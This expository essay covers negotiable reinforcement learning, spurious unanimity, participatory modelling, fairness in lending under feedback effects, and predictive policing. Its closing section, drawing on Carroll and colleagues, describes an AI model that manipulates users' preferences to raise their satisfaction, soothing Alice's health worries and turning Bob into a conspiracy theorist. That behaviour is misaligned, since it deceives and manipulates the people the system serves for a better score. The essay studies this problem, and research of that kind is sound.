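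The parties have to disagree strongly before a bet is worthwhile. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of the colour, each would expect 18 from the bet, and the robot would split the cake.

Suppose the crews in the valley think low flow in spring has an 80% chance of causing a poor catch four years later. The farmers put the chance of a poor catch at 20%, and neither side revises its estimate. Each poor catch multiplies the crews' weight relative to the farmers' by four, so after three in a row it has grown 64-fold. Good catches shift the weights the other way. But the first result takes four years to arrive, and until then the program releases water according to the original weights.

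### The losing side

Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. If the true chance of a red cake is $p$, Alice gets $30p$ on average and Bob gets $30(1-p)$, for a total of 30. An even split would give them a total of 40. They expect to get 14 more in total from the bet than from the split, but they actually get 10 less.

Over a long series of decisions, the loser can end up with almost no influence. After three observations in Alice's favour, each as lopsided as the cake's colour, her weight is 729 times Bob's, even if Bob's needs haven't changed. Critch and Russell recognise that such a contract works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after learning who won. They also note that the parties usually go on living alongside the system, which their model leaves out. For example, a fishing crew that has lost its water can still vote, sue or block the canal.

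In a longer version of the argument, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) accepts that Pareto-optimality alone doesn't make a deal acceptable, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can also be Pareto-optimal. Each party should also do at least as well as it would without an agreement. The valley could guarantee the river a minimum flow and let the parties bet only on the remaining water. This would limit the crews' losses, but it would also reduce the gains each side expects from the bet.

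Critch also describes an odd moral logic in the rule. The robot acts as if either Alice is right about the world and her wishes ought to prevail, or Bob is right and his ought to. Many people would say this confuses facts with values, since predicting the colour of a cake doesn't give Alice a better claim to eat it.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Alice and Bob both consented to the bet, but theirs is a case of *spurious unanimity*, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which circulated from 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that this kind of consent is no reason to favour an option, even though it seems a strong one.

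In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike their country's way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and people to end it. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing it. An international organisation would pay for the bridge as soon as the people agreed, but Mongin argues that it shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build.

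The cake example has the same structure. Alice wants the cake for herself and expects red, while Bob wants it for himself and expects green. They make the same choice because both their wishes and their beliefs are opposed. The valley's farmers and crews could likewise agree to a five-year trial of low river flow, because the farmers would expect the catch to hold up and the crews would expect a collapse that finally proved them right. The same false agreement can arise over voting rules. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so both groups vote to adopt a two-thirds rule.

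Mongin also describes a formal difficulty for an observer who wants to combine people's preferences into one set of probabilities and one set of utilities while respecting every unanimous preference. When people differ in both beliefs and values, the observer has to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Critch and Russell's robot avoids this by judging Alice's prospects by her beliefs and Bob's by his, rather than using one set of probabilities for both. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a wider range of preferences, including ones that treat people's beliefs more flexibly.

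A natural fix is to respect unanimity only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values behind their choice. This removes the impossibility, but Mongin shows that even a shared belief can mislead. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both happen to draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn was even, because that requires the other person to have drawn white too. Averaging their opinions would also give 10%. But someone who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white, because only a person who drew white would say 10%. The probability that the number was even is therefore 100%.

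*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) proposes a rule that respects agreement only when people share the same beliefs, and acknowledges that private information may make even this requirement too strong. Relaxing what counts as a shared belief doesn't help either. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians accept the same set of possible probabilities but still support a reform for incompatible reasons.

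### Correcting beliefs instead of betting on them

A better-informed system could serve both parties by telling them what it knows. Suppose the robot has the baker's records, which show that half the cakes are red. By those figures, the bet is worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, and the split is worth 20 each. If the robot shares the records before they choose a policy, and they believe the records, they will choose the split.

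However, they may prefer to sign the bet before learning the cake's colour. Each expects 27 from signing now, but would get 20 if they learned the colour first and then split the cake. This incentive is worrying for anyone who wants the valley's parties to study the river before they negotiate.

Critch and Russell reply that their result covers only the disagreement that remains after discussion. They assume that each party knows what the other believes and does not want to revise its own view. Where one side has evidence that the other lacks, Critch suggests that a party trade some of its weight for information. Not every disagreement comes from missing evidence, as *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* points out, so some would remain even if the parties shared all their evidence.

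One can also reply to Mongin that he was writing about an observer who judges what is best for society, which he separates from the democratic principle that people may decide for themselves. Critch and Russell have in mind parties who must consent before a shared system can exist, such as two nations that might otherwise race to build rival military AI. These parties might never consent to a system that overrode their beliefs.

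That reply is persuasive for two nations but less so for a public water authority, because the people who will want to fish the river in thirty years would have to live with the result of a bet they never placed. Betting also rewards dishonesty. Critch warns that parties may misreport their beliefs. In the valley, the crews could misreport the evidence too, since they count the fish and a poor catch would give them more weight.

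### Building one model together

Forrester, who founded system dynamics, later used it to model the growth and decline of cities. Critics objected that the model reflected his team's assumptions and left out those of people with experience of urban life. Modellers responded by developing *group model building*, in which the people who face a problem help to build the model of it. *Community-based system dynamics* goes further and trains them to build and use such models themselves. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe how this works. In the valley, the steps might look like this:

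1. **Agree on the problem.** The group draws a graph of the catch over the past thirty years and extends it with one line for the future they hope for and another for the future they fear. Modellers call this the *reference mode*. It settles what the model must explain and how far ahead it looks.
2. **Draw the causes.** The crews draw an arrow from river flow to young fish, and the farmers draw one from fishing to adult fish. Both go into the same causal loop diagram, along with any delays.
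3. **Write the equations.** The group turns the diagram into stocks and flows. Where nobody has data, they use the participants' estimates and test how much the results depend on them.
4. **Simulate.** The group compares the simulated catch with the real one, first with each theory alone and then with both. They then try out different release policies.
5. **Challenge the boundary.** Participants ask what the model leaves out, revise it and run it again.

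At the third step, system dynamics differs from much of machine learning, which starts from the available data. In system dynamics, a cause belongs in the model even if no one has measured it, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

Martin and colleagues illustrate the approach with a small lending model. Two groups of borrowers both start with an average credit score of 550, but one has an 80% chance of repaying and the other has a 60% chance. The simulation runs for 20 years, and in year 10 the lender either halves the credit score needed for a loan or gives borrowers with low scores longer to repay.

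The two changes earn the lender almost the same profit, so an objective that counted only profit would give no reason to prefer either, but their effects on borrowers are very different. Halving the required score brings in more borrowers quickly, but more of them default. Each default cuts a borrower's score sharply, so the gap between the groups widens. Longer repayment periods slow the defaults and give people time to build their scores. Both groups' average scores rise, and the weaker group gains more.

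The researchers built the model themselves as an illustration, so it doesn't show what real borrowers would have added. Borrowers might have questioned the goal, since a higher credit score is not the same as financial security. They might also have objected that people who default leave the model and have no further effect on it. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for involving affected people in building models at the scale of a global company, and that a precise model of a community's weaknesses could help someone exploit them.

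### Whether shared modelling changes minds

Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, count at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments, field experiments and before-and-after surveys. They call for more studies that cover several cases, take place in real organisations, and supplement participants' answers with objective measures. Objective measures matter because people can leave a workshop feeling they understand a river much better and still be wrong about it.

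*Group model building wins* compares two teams that worked on urban growth in Las Vegas over the same two years. One team built a system dynamics model together, and the other used ordinary group facilitation. Transcripts, interviews and documents showed marked differences in what the teams discussed and when. The paper concludes that modelling gives a better basis for sound decisions, but it compared only one team for each method, so the members or the facilitators could account for much of the difference.

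It is also hard to know whether new insights last. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2013), in *Evaluating immediate and long-term impacts of qualitative group model building workshops*, assessed four groups just before a three-hour workshop, just after, and 12 months later. Scott (2017) later reviewed the mechanisms in *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement* and concluded that the evidence points to lasting group decisions, because participants come to understand the problem in more similar ways.

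Stakeholders' views of the system can become more alike without becoming more accurate. Gerrits (2017) lists consensus among the method's goals, but a group can reach consensus because its junior members give in. If the water authority pays the facilitator, the crews may suspect that some arrows are unlikely to make it into the final diagram. One safeguard is to build a version of the model for each side of a disputed link and show everyone the results of both. If the same release policy does best in both versions, the group can adopt it without settling the argument. If not, the group knows which measurement to pay for.

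Time is another constraint. When Gerrits tested shortcuts in the procedure, most outcomes got worse. Martin and colleagues suggest adding modelling sessions to the short bursts of work in which companies plan new products. Teams would be strongly tempted to take shortcuts there, though Martin and colleagues do warn them to expect a painstaking process.

### A food charity's allocation rule

In Pittsburgh, stakeholders built much of a food allocation rule themselves. The non-profit 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations that can use it, and volunteers deliver it. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent helping staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations design a rule to replace this process.

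The 23 participants each first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A learning algorithm used each person's answers to model their judgement. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and the 15 who completed every session then chose whichever of the two represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rule.

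For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all participants wanted voting power to depend on people's roles. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A staff member sees the top twelve recipients and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice.

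Lee and colleagues tested the rule on 1,760 past donations. The table compares its choices with the staff's.

| Measure | Staff | Stakeholders' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
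| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had worried that fairer allocation would mean longer drives, but the simulation suggested that it didn't have to. The staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time. When one staff member saw that the volunteers' models gave it less weight than she had expected, she wondered whether the charity had been hearing mainly from people who complained. Some of the apparent conflict over values was a mistake about the facts. Still, the simulation replayed old donations, so it couldn't show whether volunteers would accept the new trips.

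How the researchers asked their questions affected what people appeared to believe. One staff member's written rule favoured areas with low incomes and high poverty. When she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons because it matched what she considered important in practice.

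The researchers also kept a good deal of control. They selected the eight factors partly based on whether reliable data existed, which system dynamics practice discourages. They chose the Borda count too, and three participants struggled to think of an alternative. One donor said he trusted the algorithm because he had come to know and trust the people who made it, but that is a good reason only if those people are trustworthy.

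The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff at recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients knew little about the delivery process and that the charity didn't have their contact details. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers. The final rule also included the models of eight people who left after one or two sessions and had no chance to check those models against an alternative.

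### When taking part changes little

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers that called their approach participatory and found that most asked stakeholders about narrow settings without letting them make the main design decisions. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* objects to relying on individual preferences at all. Using school assignment as its example, it argues that collecting preferences can hold back progress towards justice. Parents can rank the schools on a list, but they can't use the ranking to demand better schools.

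*The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations bring no tangible results. It suggests combining local control with common guidelines, but predicts that participation will be difficult to extend to national or international systems.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official documents behind the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, the tool has scored families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone reports a concern to the county's hotline. The county said community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. Families raised concerns in separate research from 2019, but no official document records the designers receiving, considering or rejecting those concerns. The county's ethical analysis was also limited to how accurately the tool predicts.

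The valley could avoid this by publishing every causal claim residents make, along with whether the model includes it and why. A crew member who said that warm, shallow water kills young fish could then see whether the modellers had tested the idea or dropped it.

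## When decisions change the population they act on

Loans change borrowers' credit scores, and those scores affect who can borrow next, as in the lending simulation by Martin and colleagues. Researchers often study this kind of effect through lending because a loan has a clear result and a credit score records it. They call the party that runs the system, here the bank, the *decision-maker*, and the person it decides about, here the applicant, the *decision-subject*.

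### What a loan does to a credit score

Much of the later work builds on a model from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A bank sees each applicant's credit score and lends to everyone above a cutoff. Borrowers who repay gain points, and borrowers who default lose them. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default costs 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is $p$, the average change in score is

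$$\Delta = 75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

This is positive when $p$ is above two-thirds. If the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its average gain is $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$, which is positive when $p$ is above 80%.

| Chance of repaying | Borrower's average score change | Bank's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |

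When the chance of repayment is above 80%, both sides gain on average, so a bank that wants profit will lend. Between two-thirds and 80%, the borrower gains but the bank loses, so the bank turns away people whom a loan would probably help. Below two-thirds, both lose. A rule that makes the bank lend more to a disadvantaged group can therefore help or harm that group, depending on how low the extra borrowers' scores are.

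### How equal lending rates can lower scores

To find the effect on a whole group, Liu and colleagues add up the changes for everyone who gets a loan:

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$, $\tau(x)$ is the fraction of those people who get a loan, and $\Delta(x)$ is the average score change among those who get one. In the model, a refusal leaves a score unchanged. The *outcome curve* shows how $\Delta\mu$ varies with the share of the group that gets loans, when loans go to the highest scorers first.

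Suppose a group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance.

| Share of the group that gets loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 50% | +10.5 |
| 78% | 0 |
| 85% | −2.6 |

A bank that wants only profit lends to 20% of this group. Any lending rate between 20% and 50% would be better for the group, and any rate above 78% would lower its average score.

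Suppose the bank also serves a larger group of 400 people, 85% of whom have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest a 50% chance. A regulator requires *demographic parity*, meaning that the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate. Above a rate of 40%, each extra percentage point means one more loan to the small group, which loses the bank 1.5, and four more to the large group, which earn it 2 in total. The bank therefore raises the common rate to 85%. The small group's average score falls by 2.6 points, whereas without the rule it would have risen by 10.5.

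Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's usual rate would lower the disadvantaged group's average score, and that group is a small enough part of the population. By contrast, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score in this model, provided the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's.

*Equality of opportunity* requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. This can avoid the harm that demographic parity causes, but it can also lead to too much lending. If there is a lot of inequality within the disadvantaged group, the rule can make the bank lend less to that group than it would if it only sought profit.

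Liu and colleagues tested these rules on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equality of opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. At that ratio, a bank needs a repayment chance of about 91% to break even on a loan, so it lends to fewer people in both groups, and matching the white lending rate requires fewer risky loans to Black borrowers.

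Under other conditions, both fairness rules improve the disadvantaged group's scores by more than profit maximisation does, so these results don't amount to a general case against such rules. The rules are also more likely to help if the bank underestimates that group's scores, because it then lends too little.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct objective: maximise the disadvantaged group's average score change while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of the small group. This would produce the largest possible rise in the group's average score and cost the bank 5 of its usual 180 units of profit. Demographic parity would cost it 72.5 units and lower the group's average score.

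### Policies that look best on their own data

Lending is a case of *performative prediction*, in which using a prediction changes the population it is about. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. If lenders predict that a neighbourhood won't repay its loans, they may cut off the credit that would have helped its businesses grow.

A common response to a changing population is to retrain the system on new data. Suppose $L(\theta; D)$ is the lender's loss when it applies policy $\theta$ to population $D$, and $D(\theta)$ is the population that results from using $\theta$. Retraining stops changing the policy when

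$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D(\theta_{\text{stable}}))$$

where $\arg\min$ means the policy with the lowest loss. The policy that is best once its effects count is

$$\theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D(\theta))$$

The stable policy performs better than the alternatives on the population it produced. To find the best policy, the lender has to evaluate each alternative on the population it would produce.

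Suppose the residents of a neighbourhood have a 75% chance of repaying, and the lender needs 80%. It refuses them, nothing changes, and next year's data support the same decision, so refusing is stable. But if regular lending would help local businesses and raise the chance to 85%, lending would also be stable, and would earn the lender 0.25 per loan instead of nothing. A lender that starts by refusing will never discover by retraining that lending would be profitable.

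The best policy may not be stable either. A stricter policy can appear more profitable on the data collected under the best policy, because those data don't show how borrowers would respond to the stricter one. A lender that retrained on those data would then move away from the best policy.

### When a compromise is worse for both sides

Before a lender introduces a new policy, it may consider several compromises between its own losses and fairness to applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked whether compromises that are Pareto-optimal on old data remain so after they have changed the population. For each fairness weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, they find the policy that minimises

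$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta) + \lambda\,F(\theta)$$

on the old data, where $L$ is the lender's loss and $F$ measures unfairness. They then apply each policy, update everyone's score, and measure both quantities again when the applicants return. A policy *dominates* another after deployment if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Choosing the dominated policy then benefits neither side and costs at least one of them something.

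The study measures unfairness in two ways. The *Rawlsian* measure is the loss of the worse-off group, such as its rejection rate. The *egalitarian* measure is the gap between the two groups' losses.

The main theorem concerns applicants from the disadvantaged group at the lender's exact break-even point. Suppose accepting them leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender next time than rejecting them would. If unfairness is measured by the worse-off group's rejection rate, then every fairness weight below some positive level is dominated. Giving fairness no weight is then a poor choice even for a lender that cares only about its losses on returning applicants.

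For example, suppose a default costs a lender five times what a repaid loan earns. The lender then breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is five in six, or about 83%. If repaying raises that borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, the next loan earns on average 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan. Five in six such borrowers repay the first loan and get a second, so accepting the applicant is worth about 0.33 times that profit in the next round. Borrowers who default get no second loan and cost the lender nothing more. A rejected applicant stays below the cutoff and earns the lender nothing.

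The disadvantaged group doesn't lose access to credit because of the change. Some new borrowers will default, and the lender will reject them next time, but without the change it would have rejected them both times.

The egalitarian version needs two more conditions because a lender can also narrow the gap by rejecting more people from the advantaged group. The lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must exceed its loss on the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged group, since that could open a gap in the opposite direction.

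Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theory with 500,000 simulated applicants based on American credit data, 12% of them Black. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they assumed that a rejection also lowers a score, by 50 points. The table gives the results for the Rawlsian version with three different rewards for repaying. With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655.

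| Points gained by repaying | Dominated fairness weights | Cutoff for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | about 550 |

The cutoff for white applicants stayed the same in all of these cases, but the egalitarian version raised it from about 600 to 700 when the fairness weight was near 0.4. White applicants were the large majority, so the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and its loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

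The comparison covers only the results when applicants return, so it omits the lender's losses on the first round of riskier loans. Those losses are close to zero near the break-even point. A lender that added up both rounds would therefore still gain from a slightly lower cutoff, but it might not want to lower it to 550.

### When the lender gains because applicants decline

The theorem also covers lenders that measure their loss by the accuracy of their decisions. This measure counts as errors both rejecting someone who would have repaid and accepting someone who defaults. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that accuracy can improve because applicants have become worse off.

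Suppose the two mistakes are equally costly and an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. If the lender rejects her now and again next year, the second rejection has a 50% chance of being a mistake. If it accepts her now and she defaults, her chance of repaying the next loan may fall to 20%, so rejecting her next year would be a mistake only 20% of the time. Even if repaying the first loan would leave her chance of repaying the next one at 50%, accepting her now lowers the average chance of a mistake next year from 50% to 35%. The lender's decisions become more accurate because half the applicants like her default and become less likely to repay another loan.

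The researchers reproduced this effect in an extreme version of their simulation, where repaying added no points and defaulting subtracted 150. As the fairness weight rose, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell and the lender's accuracy improved. When the researchers instead counted only the lender's gains and losses on the loans it made, no policy dominated another.

A fairness measure can have the same flaw. Suppose it counts only rejections of people who would have repaid, and rejection damages people's prospects more than default does. A group's result can then improve because rejection has made some of its members less able to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues also caution against concluding that fairness is justified only when it saves the lender money.

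### Fairness over many rounds

When a lender keeps rejecting people from one group, others in that group may stop applying. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator that includes this response. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start out richer. In the simulation, approvals encourage further applications from the same group, and richer groups apply more.

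The table compares three objectives for a lender whose learning method takes the population's response into account.

| Lender's objective | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

The penalty for unequal approval rates achieved little because the lender equalised the rates early, and the penalty then stopped affecting its decisions. Men still received four times as many loans per person because they applied four times as often. The penalty, like any rule about how to treat applicants, did not protect people who had given up applying. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%.

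A maximin rule, which rewarded raising the poorer group's wealth, overshot. Women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's, leaving a final gap of 3,082. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores the population's response, usually ended up approving nearly everyone. It earned about 1.1 million in most settings and left gaps of more than 3,000.

These results depend heavily on Eutopia's assumption that a borrower who defaults ends up no poorer than before. This favours lending, because a loan can never hurt anyone, and it means the simulator can't show the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues found. Palit and colleagues describe the simulator as a way to compare methods, and do not present their preferred objective as right for every situation.

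Gaps can also appear between groups that start out identical. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models college admissions over many generations. In the model, a college admits the most qualified students first and treats equally qualified students from both groups alike. Attending college raises the chance that the next generation will be qualified. One group sometimes moves ahead by luck. The gap tends to close, but more slowly when college makes a bigger difference to people's prospects. If members of the leading group get even a slight extra advantage, perhaps through better contacts, a lead that began by chance can become permanent. By the same logic, a lender that achieves equality once would have to keep checking that it lasts.

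### Learning only about the people it accepts

The measures above assume that someone knows which rejected applicants would have repaid, but a lender finds out only about the people it lends to. This is called the *selective labels* problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), by the same team as the study of fairness weights, examines it.

A lender that checks for equality of opportunity using only its own borrowers will always pass the test, however many creditworthy people it rejected. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the approval rate among people who would repay is 100% in every group.

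It could instead use a model to predict what rejected applicants would have done, but the errors in those predictions can distort the comparison. If the lender wants to know how far the two groups differ in their ability to repay, the gap it sees is

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + (r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap, $r_i$ is the share of group $i$ that the lender rejects, and $\epsilon_i$ is the average error in its predictions for those rejected applicants. Suppose 70% of each group would repay, but the model underestimates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points. If the lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the groups will appear to have repayment rates of 64% and 68%. The group with more rejections looks less creditworthy, even though the model's average error for rejected applicants is the same in both groups.

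The paper proposes accepting some uncertain applicants to learn about them. Its algorithm limits the observable fairness gap and discourages policies under which accepted and rejected applicants differ too much. The researchers tested it in a simulation where a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned and each lender started with 1,000 units of money.

Existing methods finished with about 1,630 units, but their approval rates for creditworthy applicants differed between groups by 30 to 41 percentage points. The new algorithm kept the difference to 5 points or less and finished with 1,246 units, so its profit was about three-fifths lower. A comparison method given data on how every rejected applicant would have behaved had a similar gap and finished with 1,157 units.

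The lender's experiments may also harm applicants. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues used, experimental loans to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying would lower their scores on average. A more cautious version of the algorithm always rejected applicants whom it would otherwise have accepted less than 25% of the time. This version kept the difference at about 5 points and finished with 1,326. In this simulation, then, the lender could limit its experiments and still be fair by this measure.

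### Patrols that shape the crime data

Police departments have a similar problem, since officers record crimes mainly where they patrol. Suppose two neighbourhoods, East and West, each have 10 crimes a day. Past records show 101 crimes in East and 100 in West. Each day, a program sends one officer to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded crime, and she detects half the crimes there. If residents report no crimes, the officer will never visit West, and after 100 days the records will show 601 crimes in East and 100 in West.

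Reports from the public slow this reinforcing loop but don't stop it. If residents report 40% of crimes, the police will learn of 7 a day in East and 4 in West. After 100 days the records will show 801 and 500, and the officer will still be in East.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated such loops using crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, with hot-spot mapping, an older practice that sends officers to areas where past crimes cluster. They tested two versions of the map, one using a month of records and the other a year.

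Each simulation ran for 300 days with either 40 or 400 officers. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so $k$ officers detected it with probability $1 - 0.5^k$. The next day's patrols depended on the crimes officers had detected and, in four of the eight settings, also on the crimes residents had reported.

PredPol had the highest average detection rate in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of police in five settings, while the one-year map had the largest in six. Replacing a predictive program with a simpler method may therefore not make policing fairer.

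But PredPol's advantage may not last. By the final day, the one-year map had the highest detection rate in six of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster than hot-spot mapping and could do worse in the long run. That conclusion depends on the measure and the map, because the racial gap in police shares grew fastest under the one-month map in five of the eight settings.

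The direction of the bias also varied. Kristian Lum and William Isaac's 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland repeatedly sent police to minority and low-income areas, but in some of the Baltimore settings, white neighbourhoods received more officers on average. A city therefore can't assume that a result from elsewhere applies to its own records.

The Baltimore study has two limits. Its "true" crimes come from official records, which omit crimes the police never learned about. Its simulated patrols also don't prevent any crime, so the study shows how policing changes the data but not how it changes people's behaviour. Relying only on victims' reports would not remove the bias. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where people reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual level of crime.

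### Deciding without a reliable model of effects

A lender could object that this advice requires a model of effects that nobody has. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative objective is only as good as its forecast of how loans affect borrowers. Palit and colleagues explain that ordinary credit data can't supply such a forecast, because the data come from a single acceptance rule and don't show how people would respond to a different one. To test other rules on real borrowers, the lender would have to use some rules that it expects to cause harm.

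The objection is right about the lack of evidence, but a lender that evaluates its policy only on old data also relies on a model, which assumes that loans don't change borrowers.

Some conclusions also hold under a wide range of assumptions. If the lender's loss depends only on the loans it makes, the condition in the theorem on fairness weights requires only that repaying one loan improves a borrower's chance of repaying the next. The lender doesn't need to know by how much. In the credit-score simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, fairness weights below 0.09 were dominated at all three sizes of reward for repaying, so a lender could rule them out without knowing which size was right.

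Other conclusions are more fragile. The next table shows how likely a borrower must be to repay before a loan is better for their score than a rejection. It assumes that a default lowers the score by 150 points.

| Points gained by repaying | If a rejection costs nothing | If a rejection costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | 53% |
| 75 | 67% | 44% |
| 150 | 50% | 33% |

For an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, a loan is better than a rejection in every row of the last column. If a rejection leaves the score unchanged, the loan is better only when repaying adds 150 points. A lender that wants to know whether it is helping such people should therefore find out what happens to those it rejects. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application may lower a real credit score, but by little compared with a default, which favours the column where a rejection leaves the score unchanged.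 A refusal might harm someone's life more than their score, for example if they needed the loan to buy a car to get to work. A score is only a proxy for how well a borrower is doing, and it doesn't measure whether debt has changed what that person wants.

The lender could measure some of these effects by choosing at random among applicants just below its cutoff and following both those it accepts and those it rejects. If its break-even point is 80% and the score changes in Liu and colleagues' model are roughly right, these applicants would gain from a loan on average. The experiment would then put fewer people at risk than one among applicants with much lower scores. The results would not show what the policy does over decades. Liu and colleagues limit their analysis to one round of lending, partly because changes in the wider economy may matter more over longer periods.

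## When decisions change what people want

Suppose the valley's fishery fails and the crews' children grow up without boats. Thirty years later, a survey may find that hardly anyone wants to fish. A program whose objective measures satisfaction would score well, because the residents no longer want what they lost. If a system can change people's preferences, satisfying those preferences doesn't show that it served them well.

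The problem is more direct for an AI assistant because it talks to the person whose wishes it follows. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but with an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

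### A reward function that can change

The standard objective scores every year with the same reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each *cognitive state* $\theta$ the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the outside world and the person:

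$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s_{t+1}$ and cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$. The reward $R_\theta(s,a)$ is the score the person would give action $a$ in state $s$ if they were in cognitive state $\theta$. We can use any $\theta$ to score an action at any time, so we can use Alice's current cognitive state to score what the assistant will do next year.

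A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Adding $\theta$ to the program's state doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide whose scores count. In the pond operator's case, adding the missing information was enough.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he changes back if the system stops showing them.

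| Bob's cognitive state | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the objective adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each step. The first exposure subtracts 100 from the total, and each later one adds 100.

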